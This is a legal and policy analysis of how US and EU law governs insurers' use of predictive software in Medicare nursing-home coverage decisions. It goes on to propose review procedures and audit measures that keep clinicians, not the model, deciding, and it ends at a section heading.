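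The US District Court for the District of Connecticut accepted testimony that patients respond to therapy at such different speeds that other patients' experience is a poor guide to how much therapy any one patient will need. The same objection could apply to a model that predicts length of stay. But a modern model compares patients on far more characteristics than the contractors did, so the court's finding doesn't settle how well such a model predicts.

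The case also challenged a target for nursing homes, which made the first decision on coverage. The government protected them from the cost of honest mistakes if the contractors later rejected no more than 5% of the days the homes had approved. Some homes responded by refusing every doubtful claim. NaviHealth's 3% and 1% targets could tempt a case manager to do the same. But the government abolished the 5% scheme before the judge ruled, so he dismissed that part of the challenge as moot without deciding whether such pressure was lawful.

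*Fox* bound the federal government in its dealings with Connecticut patients, and courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to. The contractors in the case were acting for the government, so it is open to argument whether constitutional due process also binds a private Medicare Advantage insurer. The part of the ruling about Medicare's regulations is easier to apply to such insurers, since they must now use the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare.

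### The Medicare Advantage rule

The rule that has applied since January 2024 lists what an insurer must consider. Its current text is in eCFR's *Subpart C—Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. An insurer must base every decision about medical necessity on all of the following:

- Medicare's coverage criteria
- whether the care is reasonable and necessary
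- the patient's medical history, her physicians' recommendations and the clinical notes
- the involvement of the insurer's medical director, where appropriate

The insurer may not refuse basic benefits on any other criteria. It may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must then publish them with the evidence and reasoning behind them.

A separate section, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the professional who reviews a refusal to hold a current, unrestricted licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria. Neither section sets a minimum review time or requires the reviewer to form a view before seeing a prediction. A qualified doctor's signature can therefore satisfy the rule on who reviews a refusal, but the refusal is still unlawful if it rests on the wrong basis.

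CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers dated 6 February 2024, applies the rule to predicted discharge dates. Insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but they cannot end care after a hospital stay based on the prediction "alone". The patient must no longer meet the coverage criteria when payment stops, and the insurer can establish that only by re-assessing her before it issues the termination notice. In Mrs Hale's case, someone must therefore assess her condition around day 15 instead of relying solely on the 17-day prediction made the day she arrived.

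The memo is stricter than CMS's earlier explanation of the rule. McDermott's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More* reports that CMS had contrasted decisions based on individual circumstances with reliance on software that does not account for them. nH Predict uses a patient's diagnoses, age and physical function, so an insurer could have argued that it accounts for individual circumstances. Using those inputs does not satisfy the memo, because the re-assessment must establish the patient's condition when care is about to end.

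Given the word "alone", an insurer could still combine the predicted date with a quick look at the notes and say that it had relied on both. The memo does not specify how thorough a re-assessment must be. It is also guidance, so CMS can use it to supervise insurers, but a judge could read the rule more narrowly or broadly.

If the patient appeals, the insurer has to prove that ending coverage was correct. The appeal rule that FindLaw reproduces also requires the insurer to send the patient a detailed notice with facts specific to her case. The figure of 17 days for patients like Mrs Hale describes other people, so it is not specific to her. If the insurer sends its records to the outside reviewer late, it must pay for any extra days of coverage caused by the delay. These protections are strong, but they apply only to patients who appeal.

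In April 2025, CMS announced in *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) that it would not finalise a proposal called "Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence". The requirements about individual circumstances did not depend on that proposal and still apply, so insurers cannot now let algorithms decide. The same rule clarified that a decision an insurer makes while the patient is receiving care carries the usual rights to notice and appeal.

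A year later, CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) listed no AI provision among its main changes. It ended the requirement that insurers' utilisation management committees, which oversee their rules on approving care, conduct and publish a yearly health equity analysis. Outsiders have therefore lost one possible way to find out whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups. On 20 November 2026, CMS released another proposed rule, which is not currently binding and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Its main subjects are quality ratings, brokers' pay and provider networks, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026).

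Ziegler (2026) argues in *AI-Generated Denials* that AI has made coverage decisions less accurate and harder to understand, and that the government should make insurers share more information. The current rule requires an insurer to publish its own coverage criteria, but not its model's error rate or how often its doctors depart from the model's predictions. Without those figures, an outsider would struggle to prove that the doctors were only signing off on the model's predictions.

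### California's SB 1120 and the Kaiser complaint

California law goes further than federal law in addressing software. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated health plans and insurers that use software, directly or through a contractor, to review whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. This person must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

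Under the statute, the software also may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, base its determination solely on data about a group, or "supplant" health care providers' decision-making.

A doctor who signs without opening the file breaks this law, since he hasn't reviewed or considered anything. The case is harder if he reads the file but feels unable to disagree with the software. The ban on supplanting arguably applies, because the software has taken over the judgement that the law reserves for him. But the statute does not define "supplant", and a plan could reply that he was always free to decide otherwise.

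SB 1120 probably does not protect Mrs Hale even if she lives in California. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which is why the court dismissed most of the claims in the Lokken lawsuit. Another federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. SB 1120 matters most for people with state-regulated commercial insurance.

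A complaint from July 2026 may show how far the law extends. The National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to the state's Department of Managed Health Care about Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients. According to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*, people who think they may have anxiety or depression can fill in a multiple-choice questionnaire on Kaiser's e-visit tool. The union says the tool then instantly recommends an appointment, virtual therapy, a class or a self-care app. Union members say they have seen no evidence that a licensed mental health clinician reads the answers first.

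Kaiser denies that the tool makes clinical decisions. A spokesperson said that licensed professionals still make those decisions, that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients or determine medical necessity, and that patients can phone a person instead. Kaiser wrote in a blog post the previous year that a health care professional reviews the answers and that members receive a reply within four hours. The union objects that recommendations arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the answers. Both accounts could be partly true if the tool first suggests a type of care and a professional reviews the answers and sends a message later. The dispute would then be about whether that review can change where the patient goes.

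Staff say that before 2023, licensed clinicians took patients' histories by phone and could notice their tone of voice. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that people with depression often play down their symptoms, which a questionnaire may miss. Harimandir Khalsa, a Kaiser triage clinician, says in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) that her team shrank from nine people to three in just over three years, and that on a typical day up to a third of her calls are with patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. The union was in a long contract dispute with Kaiser, so it had a reason to press the complaint hard. These accounts are evidence of a change in staffing and of frustrated patients, but they don't establish how often the tool sent someone to the wrong care.

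The union's legal argument has a weak point even if its facts are right. SB 1120 covers reviews of medical necessity and refers to care that a provider has requested. When a patient fills in a questionnaire at home, no provider has requested care yet, so the tool may not be reviewing a request. The union could answer that sending someone to an app when she needs a therapist delays or modifies her care just as a refusal would. The regulator has confirmed it is investigating and says the details are confidential. It also says no union had previously complained about a health plan's use of algorithms in mental health care.

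### The WISeR pilot

CMS is now testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in January 2026 in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and CMS plans to run it for six years. Technology companies review requests for selected services, such as implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, but not nursing-home stays.

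CMS promises that appropriately licensed clinicians will determine every recommendation for non-payment. The companies may therefore use software to approve a request, but a clinician must make any decision that Medicare should not pay. "Determine" ordinarily means more than "sign", but the promise includes no way to tell whether a clinician made the decision or accepted the software's answer.

The companies also earn a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for care they judge unnecessary. CMS adjusts their payments based on the quality of their work, and providers can resubmit a request as often as they like. Those measures may limit wrongful refusals, but a company still has a reason to prefer clinicians who agree with a model that often recommends refusal.

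*Fox* may be more relevant to WISeR than to Medicare Advantage, because the WISeR companies, like the contractors in Connecticut, review care for traditional Medicare. A patient could argue that a model's fixed threshold is a rule of thumb if the reviewer considers nothing else. That argument would extend a ruling about one type of care in one state, and a court might well find that a model using dozens of facts about the patient is different from a 50-foot walking test.

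### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives patients the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing to fund a patient's care would normally have such an effect, but a prediction that a nurse uses only to decide when to order a walking frame probably would not.

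The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law like Australia's on aged-care funding might fit the second exception if it included adequate safeguards. Decisions that use health data also require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

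Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not name a profession that must decide or list the records to consider. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by adding a person at the end as a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are influential but, like the CMS memo, do not bind a court.

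The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If so, she would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have been responsible for the decision.

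The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that the law would otherwise leave a gap in people's protection.

It is now settled that a company can be making a decision under Article 22 even if another organisation formally makes the final one, but how far this applies to health care is debatable. A European contractor that sold predicted discharge dates to insurers would closely resemble SCHUFA if the insurers nearly always stopped paying on those dates. When a single insurer both runs the model and employs the doctor, no outside company supplies the score, and a court would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies. The guidelines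 on token involvement suggest that it does. The Court also didn't specify how often an organisation must follow a score to rely on it "strongly", so an insurer that departs from its predictions in one case in ten can't be sure whether its reliance counts.

The GDPR applies to public and private bodies, but it wouldn't cover an American insurer's decision about an American patient in Ohio. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone who relies on it should check the current text.

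### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

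A software screen with no way to enter a different answer would fail Article 14. If the screen has an override button but the organisation forbids staff to press it, the organisation would be failing in its duty to give them authority. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each result before it takes effect, or sets a minimum number of overrides. A nominal sign-off could therefore comply even if the doctor has never disagreed with the software, provided he is trained and truly able to do so. One could reasonably argue that fear of a poor appraisal deprives him of the necessary authority, but case law has not yet settled the question.

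The Act's list of high-risk uses covers health care unevenly. It includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people can receive or keep essential benefits and services, including health care. It also includes emergency triage, and pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance. A model that a private insurer uses to end payment on an existing policy does not clearly fit any of these categories, which is surprising given how much such a decision can matter. As adopted in 2024, the Act separately covers AI in medical devices that need outside certification, which could include some hospital software that recommends when to treat or discharge patients.

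None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### A doctor who never departs from the date

Dr Moss, a fictional medical director, signs every denial of further nursing-home care at his company. Case managers send him each file shortly before the predicted date. He has signed 600 denials in a year, and in every case payment ended on the predicted date. No rule stops him from choosing another date, and nobody has reprimanded him.

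| Law | Does it reach Dr Moss's denials? | Is his signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| *Fox v. Bowen* | Not directly, unless he decides for traditional Medicare in Connecticut | No, if he applies the date as a rule of thumb |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Yes, if he works for such a plan | No, the decision must rest on the patient's own condition |
| SB 1120 | Yes, if California regulates the plan and federal law doesn't override the statute | No, he must review and consider her case |
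| WISeR | No, it does not cover nursing-home stays | Not applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the GDPR covers the company | Probably not, if he has no real influence |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, from December 2027, if he decides for a public body in the EU | Perhaps, if he is trained and able to disagree |

The 600 denials are suspicious, but how suspicious depends on the model. If it predicts the median time that patients need care, about half will still need care on the predicted date. If recoveries are independent, the chance that 20 patients in a row will all have recovered by then is 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million. If the model instead sets a later date, by which 95% of patients have recovered, the chance is about 36% for 20 patients but close to zero for 600. He also never stops payment before the predicted date, which would be odd if he were looking only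 at need, but he may not see the files any sooner.

These numbers could justify an investigation, but an investigator would have to read the files to establish whether any particular denial was illegal. If Mrs Hale's file contains a new assessment from day 15 showing that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and Dr Moss read it and applied Medicare's criteria, her denial can be lawful under the Medicare Advantage rule even though it matches the prediction. If the file contains only the therapist's note that she can't use the toilet alone, the number 17 and Dr Moss's signature, he has formally reviewed the denial, but the insurer has no lawful basis for it.

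## Designing a review in which the clinician decides

An insurer can arrange its reviews so that a doctor like Dr Moss never receives a file containing only a therapist's note, a predicted date and a space for his signature. The procedure for doing this has nine steps, most of which hospitals and public agencies could adapt. Experiments support some steps, but others rest mainly on reasoning and on what went wrong at NaviHealth, so those are sensible precautions that still need testing.

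One reported case helps show what each step would change. In *Statement for the Record*, Fallon (2023) told the Senate about a nursing-home patient whose nH Predict report gave an average stay of 13.2 days for similar people. She said the report indicated discharge at that point, although the patient was prescribed another 16 days of intravenous medicine, until about day 29. The plan did not pay for those days.

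Fallon was writing for LeadingAge, the nursing-home association, and heard the story from an unnamed member. Her statement doesn't include the diagnosis, NaviHealth's side or whether the patient could have had the medicine at home, so the case can't prove that the denial was wrong. It is still a good test of a review procedure, because anyone who read the prescription would have known what to ask.

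### 1. Name who may continue, shorten or end care

The insurer should write down which staff may extend a stay, shorten it or stop payment. Ending care early should be harder than extending it, because patients bear most of the harm when care ends too soon. A case manager could extend care on her own, but ending it early would require a new assessment of the patient and then a physician's decision.

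Physicians at NaviHealth overturned recommendations to continue care, so the rule also needs to keep an extension in force until its stated end date, unless someone records a change in the patient's condition.

In the 13.2-day case, the case manager would read the prescription and approve care until day 29. Anyone who wanted to end care on day 13 would have to arrange an assessment by about day 11, because the patient must have two days' notice. They would also have to explain why someone on a drip no longer needed daily skilled care.

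Each extension should also last until something is due to change. According to Fallon, approvals often cover only five to seven days, and a request can run to 40 or 50 pages. Weekly approvals would mean three requests and up to 150 pages for a treatment whose end date everybody already knew.

In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report some evidence on what clinicians need before they will approve a decision. In their Shared CAIRE project, 21 British doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The researchers compared five ways of using AI with ordinary consultations. They wrote the AI's output themselves and made some of it conflict with clinical guidance.

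In one arrangement, the AI had already agreed a treatment with the patient, and the doctor could either sign it off or arrange an appointment. Every doctor who faced this choice asked to see the patient. The mock clinic had no waiting list, so an extra appointment didn't delay anyone else's care, and busy doctors might sign more readily. But the result suggests that doctors don't think a choice between approval and veto gives them enough to decide on.

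Insurers will object that staff who can extend stays without permission will extend them too long, especially under pressure from nursing homes that are paid by the day. Some staff will, but the insurer can review a sample of long extensions afterwards and talk to staff whose reasons are poor, without cutting short the stays they approved.

### 2. Record a judgement before seeing the prediction

Before the software displays its estimate, a clinician should record what care the patient needs, for how long and why. For the patient in Fallon's example, that might be "daily intravenous medicine until day 29, then reassess". When the software then displays its estimate of 13.2 days, the record already shows that the clinician's differs by about 16 days.

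Seeing an AI's estimate before deciding can change a clinician's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, participants moved their estimates towards the AI's and gave the AI's estimates nearly as much weight as their own independent ones.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, directly tested whether it matters when clinicians see an AI's answers. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers at once, while others saw them only after recording their own. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took about as long as the first.

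A drawback of recording a view first was that radiologists who did so rarely changed their minds and, when they disagreed with the AI, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Because the AI was more accurate than they were, they may have got some cases wrong by keeping their own answers. But the group who saw the AI's answers immediately gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also copied its mistakes.

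Doctors were more willing than the radiologists to revise their answers in the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The 70 doctors worked through difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after consulting it, and the difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI gave them a written comparison of its opinion with theirs, which may have made revising easier than it was for the radiologists.

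However, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better on those same parts of the test, which is the best evidence against having doctors record their own judgement first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being swayed by it usually helped. In another trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's, and the AI was more accurate than they were.

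A predicted length of stay doesn't measure need, so even an accurate prediction can lead a clinician towards the wrong discharge date. The case for having clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the prediction is therefore stronger for discharges than for diagnoses.

Answering first seems to add little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who did so took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded people who had not followed the instructions.

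It may be harder to find someone who has not already seen the prediction. By day 10, a NaviHealth case manager may have known it for more than a week. A treating therapist who has never seen it could record the judgement instead. An insurer could also hide the prediction from case managers in a random sample of cases, much as *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) withheld advice on one case per clinician to see what they decided unaided. That would show how staff decide without the prediction, but it would not protect patients whose case managers still saw it.

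The insurer should also keep the case manager's recorded judgement out of the model's input, because the model's agreement with her is much weaker evidence that she is right if her opinion was in its input. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it was drawing on the doctors' answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gives a relevant warning in its title.

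### 3. Show the range, the comparison group and the missing facts

An average length of stay may not be close to any patient's actual stay. Suppose nH Predict had compared the patient with ten others, of whom eight left after 9 days and two, who were on long courses of antibiotics, left after 30. The average is 13.2 days, but none of the ten left within four days of that. A case manager who saw all ten stays would ask which group her patient resembled.

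The display should therefore show the spread of earlier patients' stays and describe those patients. In particular, it should show whether any of them left because an insurer stopped paying. It should also list relevant facts that the model did not use. Ross and Herman do not list prescriptions among the model's inputs, so the screen might read: "Similar patients stayed 9 to 30 days. This estimate does not use current prescriptions or anything that has happened since admission."

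Each input also needs a source and a date. A therapist can't correct an input she doesn't know exists. LeadingAge's members told Fallon they did not know where contractors got some of their information about patients' mental capacity, since nobody had asked the nursing homes for the usual screening test results.

The doctors in the Shared CAIRE study generally preferred an AI that gave them relevant facts and risk figures without recommending a treatment. Lawton and colleagues advise health services to use only tools of this kind until product liability law changes. The study is better evidence of what doctors like than of what leads to good decisions. The distinction is still useful for discharges, because a "target discharge date" is effectively a recommendation, unlike a range showing how long earlier stays lasted.

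A range of 9 to 30 days is useless for setting a date, and managers may complain about it, but if the model can't narrow the range, a single figure only hides that. Clutter is the more practical risk, since some doctors in the study disliked searching through long transcripts of the AI's conversations with patients and preferred short points. The range and the missing facts should fit in a few lines, with the details a click away.

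### 4. Set facts that block a discharge date

Some facts should stop the software from issuing a termination notice until a person has dealt with them. The clearest example is treatment that a doctor has prescribed beyond the proposed termination date. In the 13.2-day case, the block would have stayed in place until day 29 or until someone recorded another safe way to give the medicine. The software only has to compare two dates, so it could easily check every patient each night.

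Such a check might also have helped another patient Ross and Herman describe, Michelle Freed's 69-year-old mother. She had had back surgery, an infection and a coma, and was still receiving intravenous antibiotics when her first payment denial arrived. The nursing home won an appeal, but more denials followed. She eventually went home needing a feeding tube for 15 hours a day, developed pressure sores and had to visit an emergency department.

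Tube feeding, severe pressure sores and an order to keep weight off a broken leg could also go on the list. None of these facts proves that a patient must stay in a nursing home, but a block only requires someone to explain how the patient will manage elsewhere.

Insurers can reasonably reply that intravenous treatment doesn't always require a nursing home. One of LeadingAge's members said Aetna's case managers may end care once a patient on daily intravenous medicine can walk 50 feet and get into a car to reach an outpatient clinic. That works well for some patients, but a person who can walk 50 feet once may not manage 16 return journeys. To lift the block, the case manager should have to name the clinic or visiting nurse, confirm the first appointment and record how the patient will get there or who will let the nurse in.

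A list like this can also be used against patients. In a training document, NaviHealth told case managers that if a nursing home objected to discharging someone with a feeding tube, they should point out that the tube had to supply 26% of the patient's daily calories to count as a skilled service under Medicare's rules. But a patient below that figure may need skilled care for another reason. The insurer's policy should therefore say that a listed fact can delay the end of care, but that its absence is never a reason to end it.

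### 5. Ask for reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing is less work. The case manager in the 13.2-day case could accept day 13 with one click but would have to write a paragraph to choose day 29. If both choices required a reason, she would have to explain what would happen to the remaining 16 days of medicine when she accepted day 13.

Doctors already feel this imbalance. Lawton and colleagues point out that a doctor who rejects an AI's advice will have to justify that choice if the patient comes to harm. They cite research in which jurors considered accepting AI advice more reasonable than rejecting it, even when the advice was non-standard. All the doctors in their own study expected to be liable for any harm, whatever the AI had recommended.

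The researchers use the term "algorithmic deference" for following a recommendation despite doubts about it, perhaps to avoid blame. It differs from automation bias because the person may know the recommendation is poor. One doctor in the study felt some pressure to start a patient on insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes if the AI had not been there.

Lawton and colleagues also cite a survey of 929 doctors in which 54% said they would be confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. Doctors in the mock consultations showed much more self-doubt than the survey suggested. The researchers had planted some bad advice, which may have made disagreement more awkward than usual, but doctors may also overestimate how easily they would disagree.

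Asking doctors for reasons both when they agree with a recommendation and when they disagree makes the effort more equal, but a doctor who disagrees still takes the greater legal risk. Lawton and colleagues recommend written guidance stating that the organisation does not expect clinicians to defer to AI. An employer could also promise to defend anyone who departs from a prediction for a recorded clinical reason.

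Written reasons can easily become boilerplate. Fallon says that many plans already send what look like form letters, with little or no detail about why they refused care. To discourage this, the form could ask for one fact about the patient from the past two days that the model did not have. The entry would need to be as specific as "walked to the toilet alone on Monday and Tuesday", rather than "has met therapy goals". Some people will still invent a justification for what they were going to do anyway, but a specific claim is easier to check.

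### 6. Make a reviewer answer the colleague he overrules

Suppose the case manager has written that the patient needs intravenous medicine until day 29, and the physician reviewer wants to stop paying on day 13. The reviewer should have to answer her objection in writing before payment stops. The average stay of similar patients doesn't answer it, because it doesn't show who will give the next dose. A good answer, which might well change her mind, would be that a nurse will visit the patient's home daily from day 14 and that the family has agreed.

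Requiring the physician to reply would not guarantee good judgement, but the physician would at least have to open the file and find the objection, which one NaviHealth reviewer apparently did not always do. If the physician and the person who objected still disagreed, a second physician who had not seen the prediction could decide.

Care must continue while they settle it. AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, a nursing-home trade association's summary of the inspector general's findings, says that patients who appealed refusals of nursing-home care waited an average of six days for a decision, and that 17% waited ten days or more. Those appeals concerned admissions, and patients whose coverage is ending have a faster appeal process. But in a six-day gap, the patient would miss more than a third of the remaining 16 days of medicine.

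Fallon describes a Minnesota couple who lost their appeal and paid roughly $1,000 for two more days in a nursing home. An insurer that continued care while giving its physicians two days to reply might pay about that much per dispute, or less at its negotiated rates. Rushing the decision can put patients at risk. The woman fell on her first night at home, and her 83-year-old husband had to call the fire department to lift her.

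A duty to reply could also make physicians too reluctant to overrule a colleague who is wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave second opinions on the breast scans of 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. The odds that they would overturn an incorrect first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The radiologists were not asked to justify overruling anyone, so physicians may be reluctant to contradict a colleague even when they don't have to explain why.

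The physician should therefore have to write a reply only when he wants to end care that the case manager would continue. If she wrongly recommends a denial, he should be able to extend care without extra paperwork. He should also read the clinical notes before he reads her recommendation, for the same reason that she records her own view before seeing the prediction.

### 7. Keep agreement with the model out of performance targets

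The first six steps will achieve little if staff are penalized for using them. The hypothetical case manager has 51 spare days a year under a 1% target, and the extension for the patient on intravenous medicine would use 16 of them, nearly a third. She might approve it anyway and then be stricter with the next patient.

No rating, bonus, ranking or retraining should depend on how closely stays match the predictions, whether for one patient or in total. This rule should also cover close substitutes, such as average length of stay and the number of extensions or appeals. If a supervisor shows the team a figure every month, it can work as a target even if nobody calls it one.

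Lawton and colleagues urge health organisations not to reward deference to algorithms, even when AI makes work faster. They did not test the effect of targets, so the case for this step rests on reasoning about incentives and on what NaviHealth's former employees described.

An insurer will ask how it can control spending without the target, and it may have a lot to lose. Ross and Herman cite a 2022 paper in which Optum executives reported that NaviHealth saved more than 20% per episode of care on average. That figure covers everything the company does, so an insurer that removed the target might lose only a small part of the savings. But some stays would probably get longer.

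It can still reward good discharge planning and measure whether case managers reassess patients when they should. Finance staff could also use predictions to forecast spending for a whole plan, as long as nobody turns those forecasts into limits for individual case managers.

Requiring a minimum number of overrides would also be a mistake. If a manager told staff to disagree with 5% of predictions, staff would find 5% to disagree with, and the manager could no longer learn anything about their judgement from the numbers.

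### 8. Budget the time

The case manager whom Ross and Herman watched at work had 27 patients, which allows about 89 minutes for each in a 40-hour week. In a recent week, when the list reached 40 patients, the average fell to 60 minutes. That time also had to cover meetings, gathering records, and speaking to patients, families and nursing homes. The case manager said it was impossible to process everything and call everyone as the company expected.

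The table estimates whether the new steps would fit. Apart from the first row, the figures are invented. They assume that meetings, training and breaks take eight hours a week and that existing work takes 45 minutes per patient. Recording a judgement, reading the estimate and writing a reason take another ten minutes a week. Each patient also needs one 30-minute assessment near the end of a 17-day stay, or about 12 minutes a week on average.

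| Minutes per patient per week | 27 patients | 40 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 40-hour week | 89 | 60 |
| After meetings, training and breaks | 71 | 48 |
| After existing work on the patient | 26 | 3 |
| Needed for the new steps | 22 | 22 |

The steps just fit into the case manager's week with 27 patients, but with 40 the case manager is almost 13 hours short every week. On these assumptions, nobody should have more than 28 patients, and an insurer that usually gave its case managers 40 would need about 43% more of them. If 40 was a rare peak and 27 the norm, the insurer might need only temporary cover. Any organisation can replace these assumptions with its own figures by timing its staff for a few weeks.

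Physicians also need enough time for each case. If each of NaviHealth's 2,000 or so case managers had 27 patients with 17-day stays, about 22,000 stays would end each week, or 182 for each of its 122 medical directors. Reviewing all of them would leave 13 minutes per case and no time for admissions or other work. If only one stay in five needed a physician's decision, each director would have about 66 minutes per case. The insurer should therefore reserve physicians for disputed endings and refusals, and let patients who are ready and willing to leave go home without a physician's decision.

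Time pressure also increases the model's influence, as *Stuck on Suggestions* found with participants' estimates. A case manager with three spare minutes may not notice that the patient's prescription runs past the predicted date. Even if she does, she won't have time to ring the doctor who wrote it.

### 9. Treat a new target, default or permission rule as a new use

An organisation can drift from advisory to binding use of a tool without changing the software. Lawton and colleagues warn that a tool can become a recommendation system if someone links it to a rule. For example, a hospital might buy software to help with diagnosis and then connect it to a protocol that requires a particular treatment. Similarly, someone took an average of 13.2 days from a planning report and used it as a discharge date.

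Managers should need approval for any change that affects what happens to a person who departs from the prediction. Such changes would include setting a new target, having the software fill in a date automatically, requiring staff to ask before going past that date, and scheduling reviews around the predicted date. A new colour scheme would not need approval unless it made dates after the prediction look like errors.

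Whoever proposes the change should explain which decision it will affect, why the prediction suits that decision and what will happen to staff who disagree. Approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, so that somebody has to justify the change again with evidence of its effects. Medicare Advantage insurers already have utilisation management committees, which could review these changes if they included frontline staff and clinicians from outside the company. A committee of the managers responsible for savings would be a poor choice.

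This will slow some harmless improvements, and managers under pressure may avoid the process by calling a new rule "guidance". One protection is to give all staff a list of approved uses and allow them to ignore any instruction that isn't on it. If a supervisor then told the case manager to get permission before keeping the patient past day 13, she could check the list, find no such rule and approve the stay until day 29.

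## Checking that human review is real

An insurer can adopt every step of such a procedure on paper while its physicians keep signing whatever they are sent. Its records may reveal this, since they can usually show how often staff depart from the model's recommendations, how long reviews take and how many denials are overturned on appeal, though all three figures are easy to misread. Planted errors and blind audits cost more, but they test the review directly.

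### The override rate

Suppose staff overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. If the model was wrong in 20 cases, they may have caught every error, but if it was wrong in 150, they missed at least 130. They may also have overridden correct recommendations, which adds new errors.

| Recommendations the model gets wrong | Mistakes left if every override is right | Mistakes left if every override is wrong |
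|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| 150 of 1,000 | 130 | 170 |

It can be hard to tell from a low override rate whether human review is real, as Poland's job centres show. From 2014 to 2019, they used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could apply for. The computer scored 24 items, such as age, disability and the main obstacle to finding work, and proposed a group, but the clerk had the final say. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1% of cases. Later figures were higher, but still below 4%.

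The ministry would have been wrong to take this as proof of a good system, because in an official evaluation 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to give a justification only when they departed from the software's proposal.

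Nobody could have worked out how many proposals were wrong. Officials had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the other two, without testing whether the groups matched people's needs.

Some clerks changed the answers they entered to get the group they wanted, and those cases appeared in the statistics as agreement. In many offices the computer's proposal was effectively final, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment. A national override rate of 1% could come from 100 equal-sized offices that each override 1% of results, or from 90 that never override and ten that override 10%.

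An organisation should therefore break the override rate down by office, reviewer and direction, and log any answer that staff change after seeing the result. It should also record which overrides survived, because a count of NaviHealth case managers' recommendations to continue care would have looked healthy even where physicians later reversed them. Changes in the override rate over time are often more informative than its level. If a team's rate falls from 8% to 2% in the month after a new target takes effect, and neither the model nor the mix of patients has changed, the target is the most likely explanation.

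### Time per review and Cigna's PxDx system

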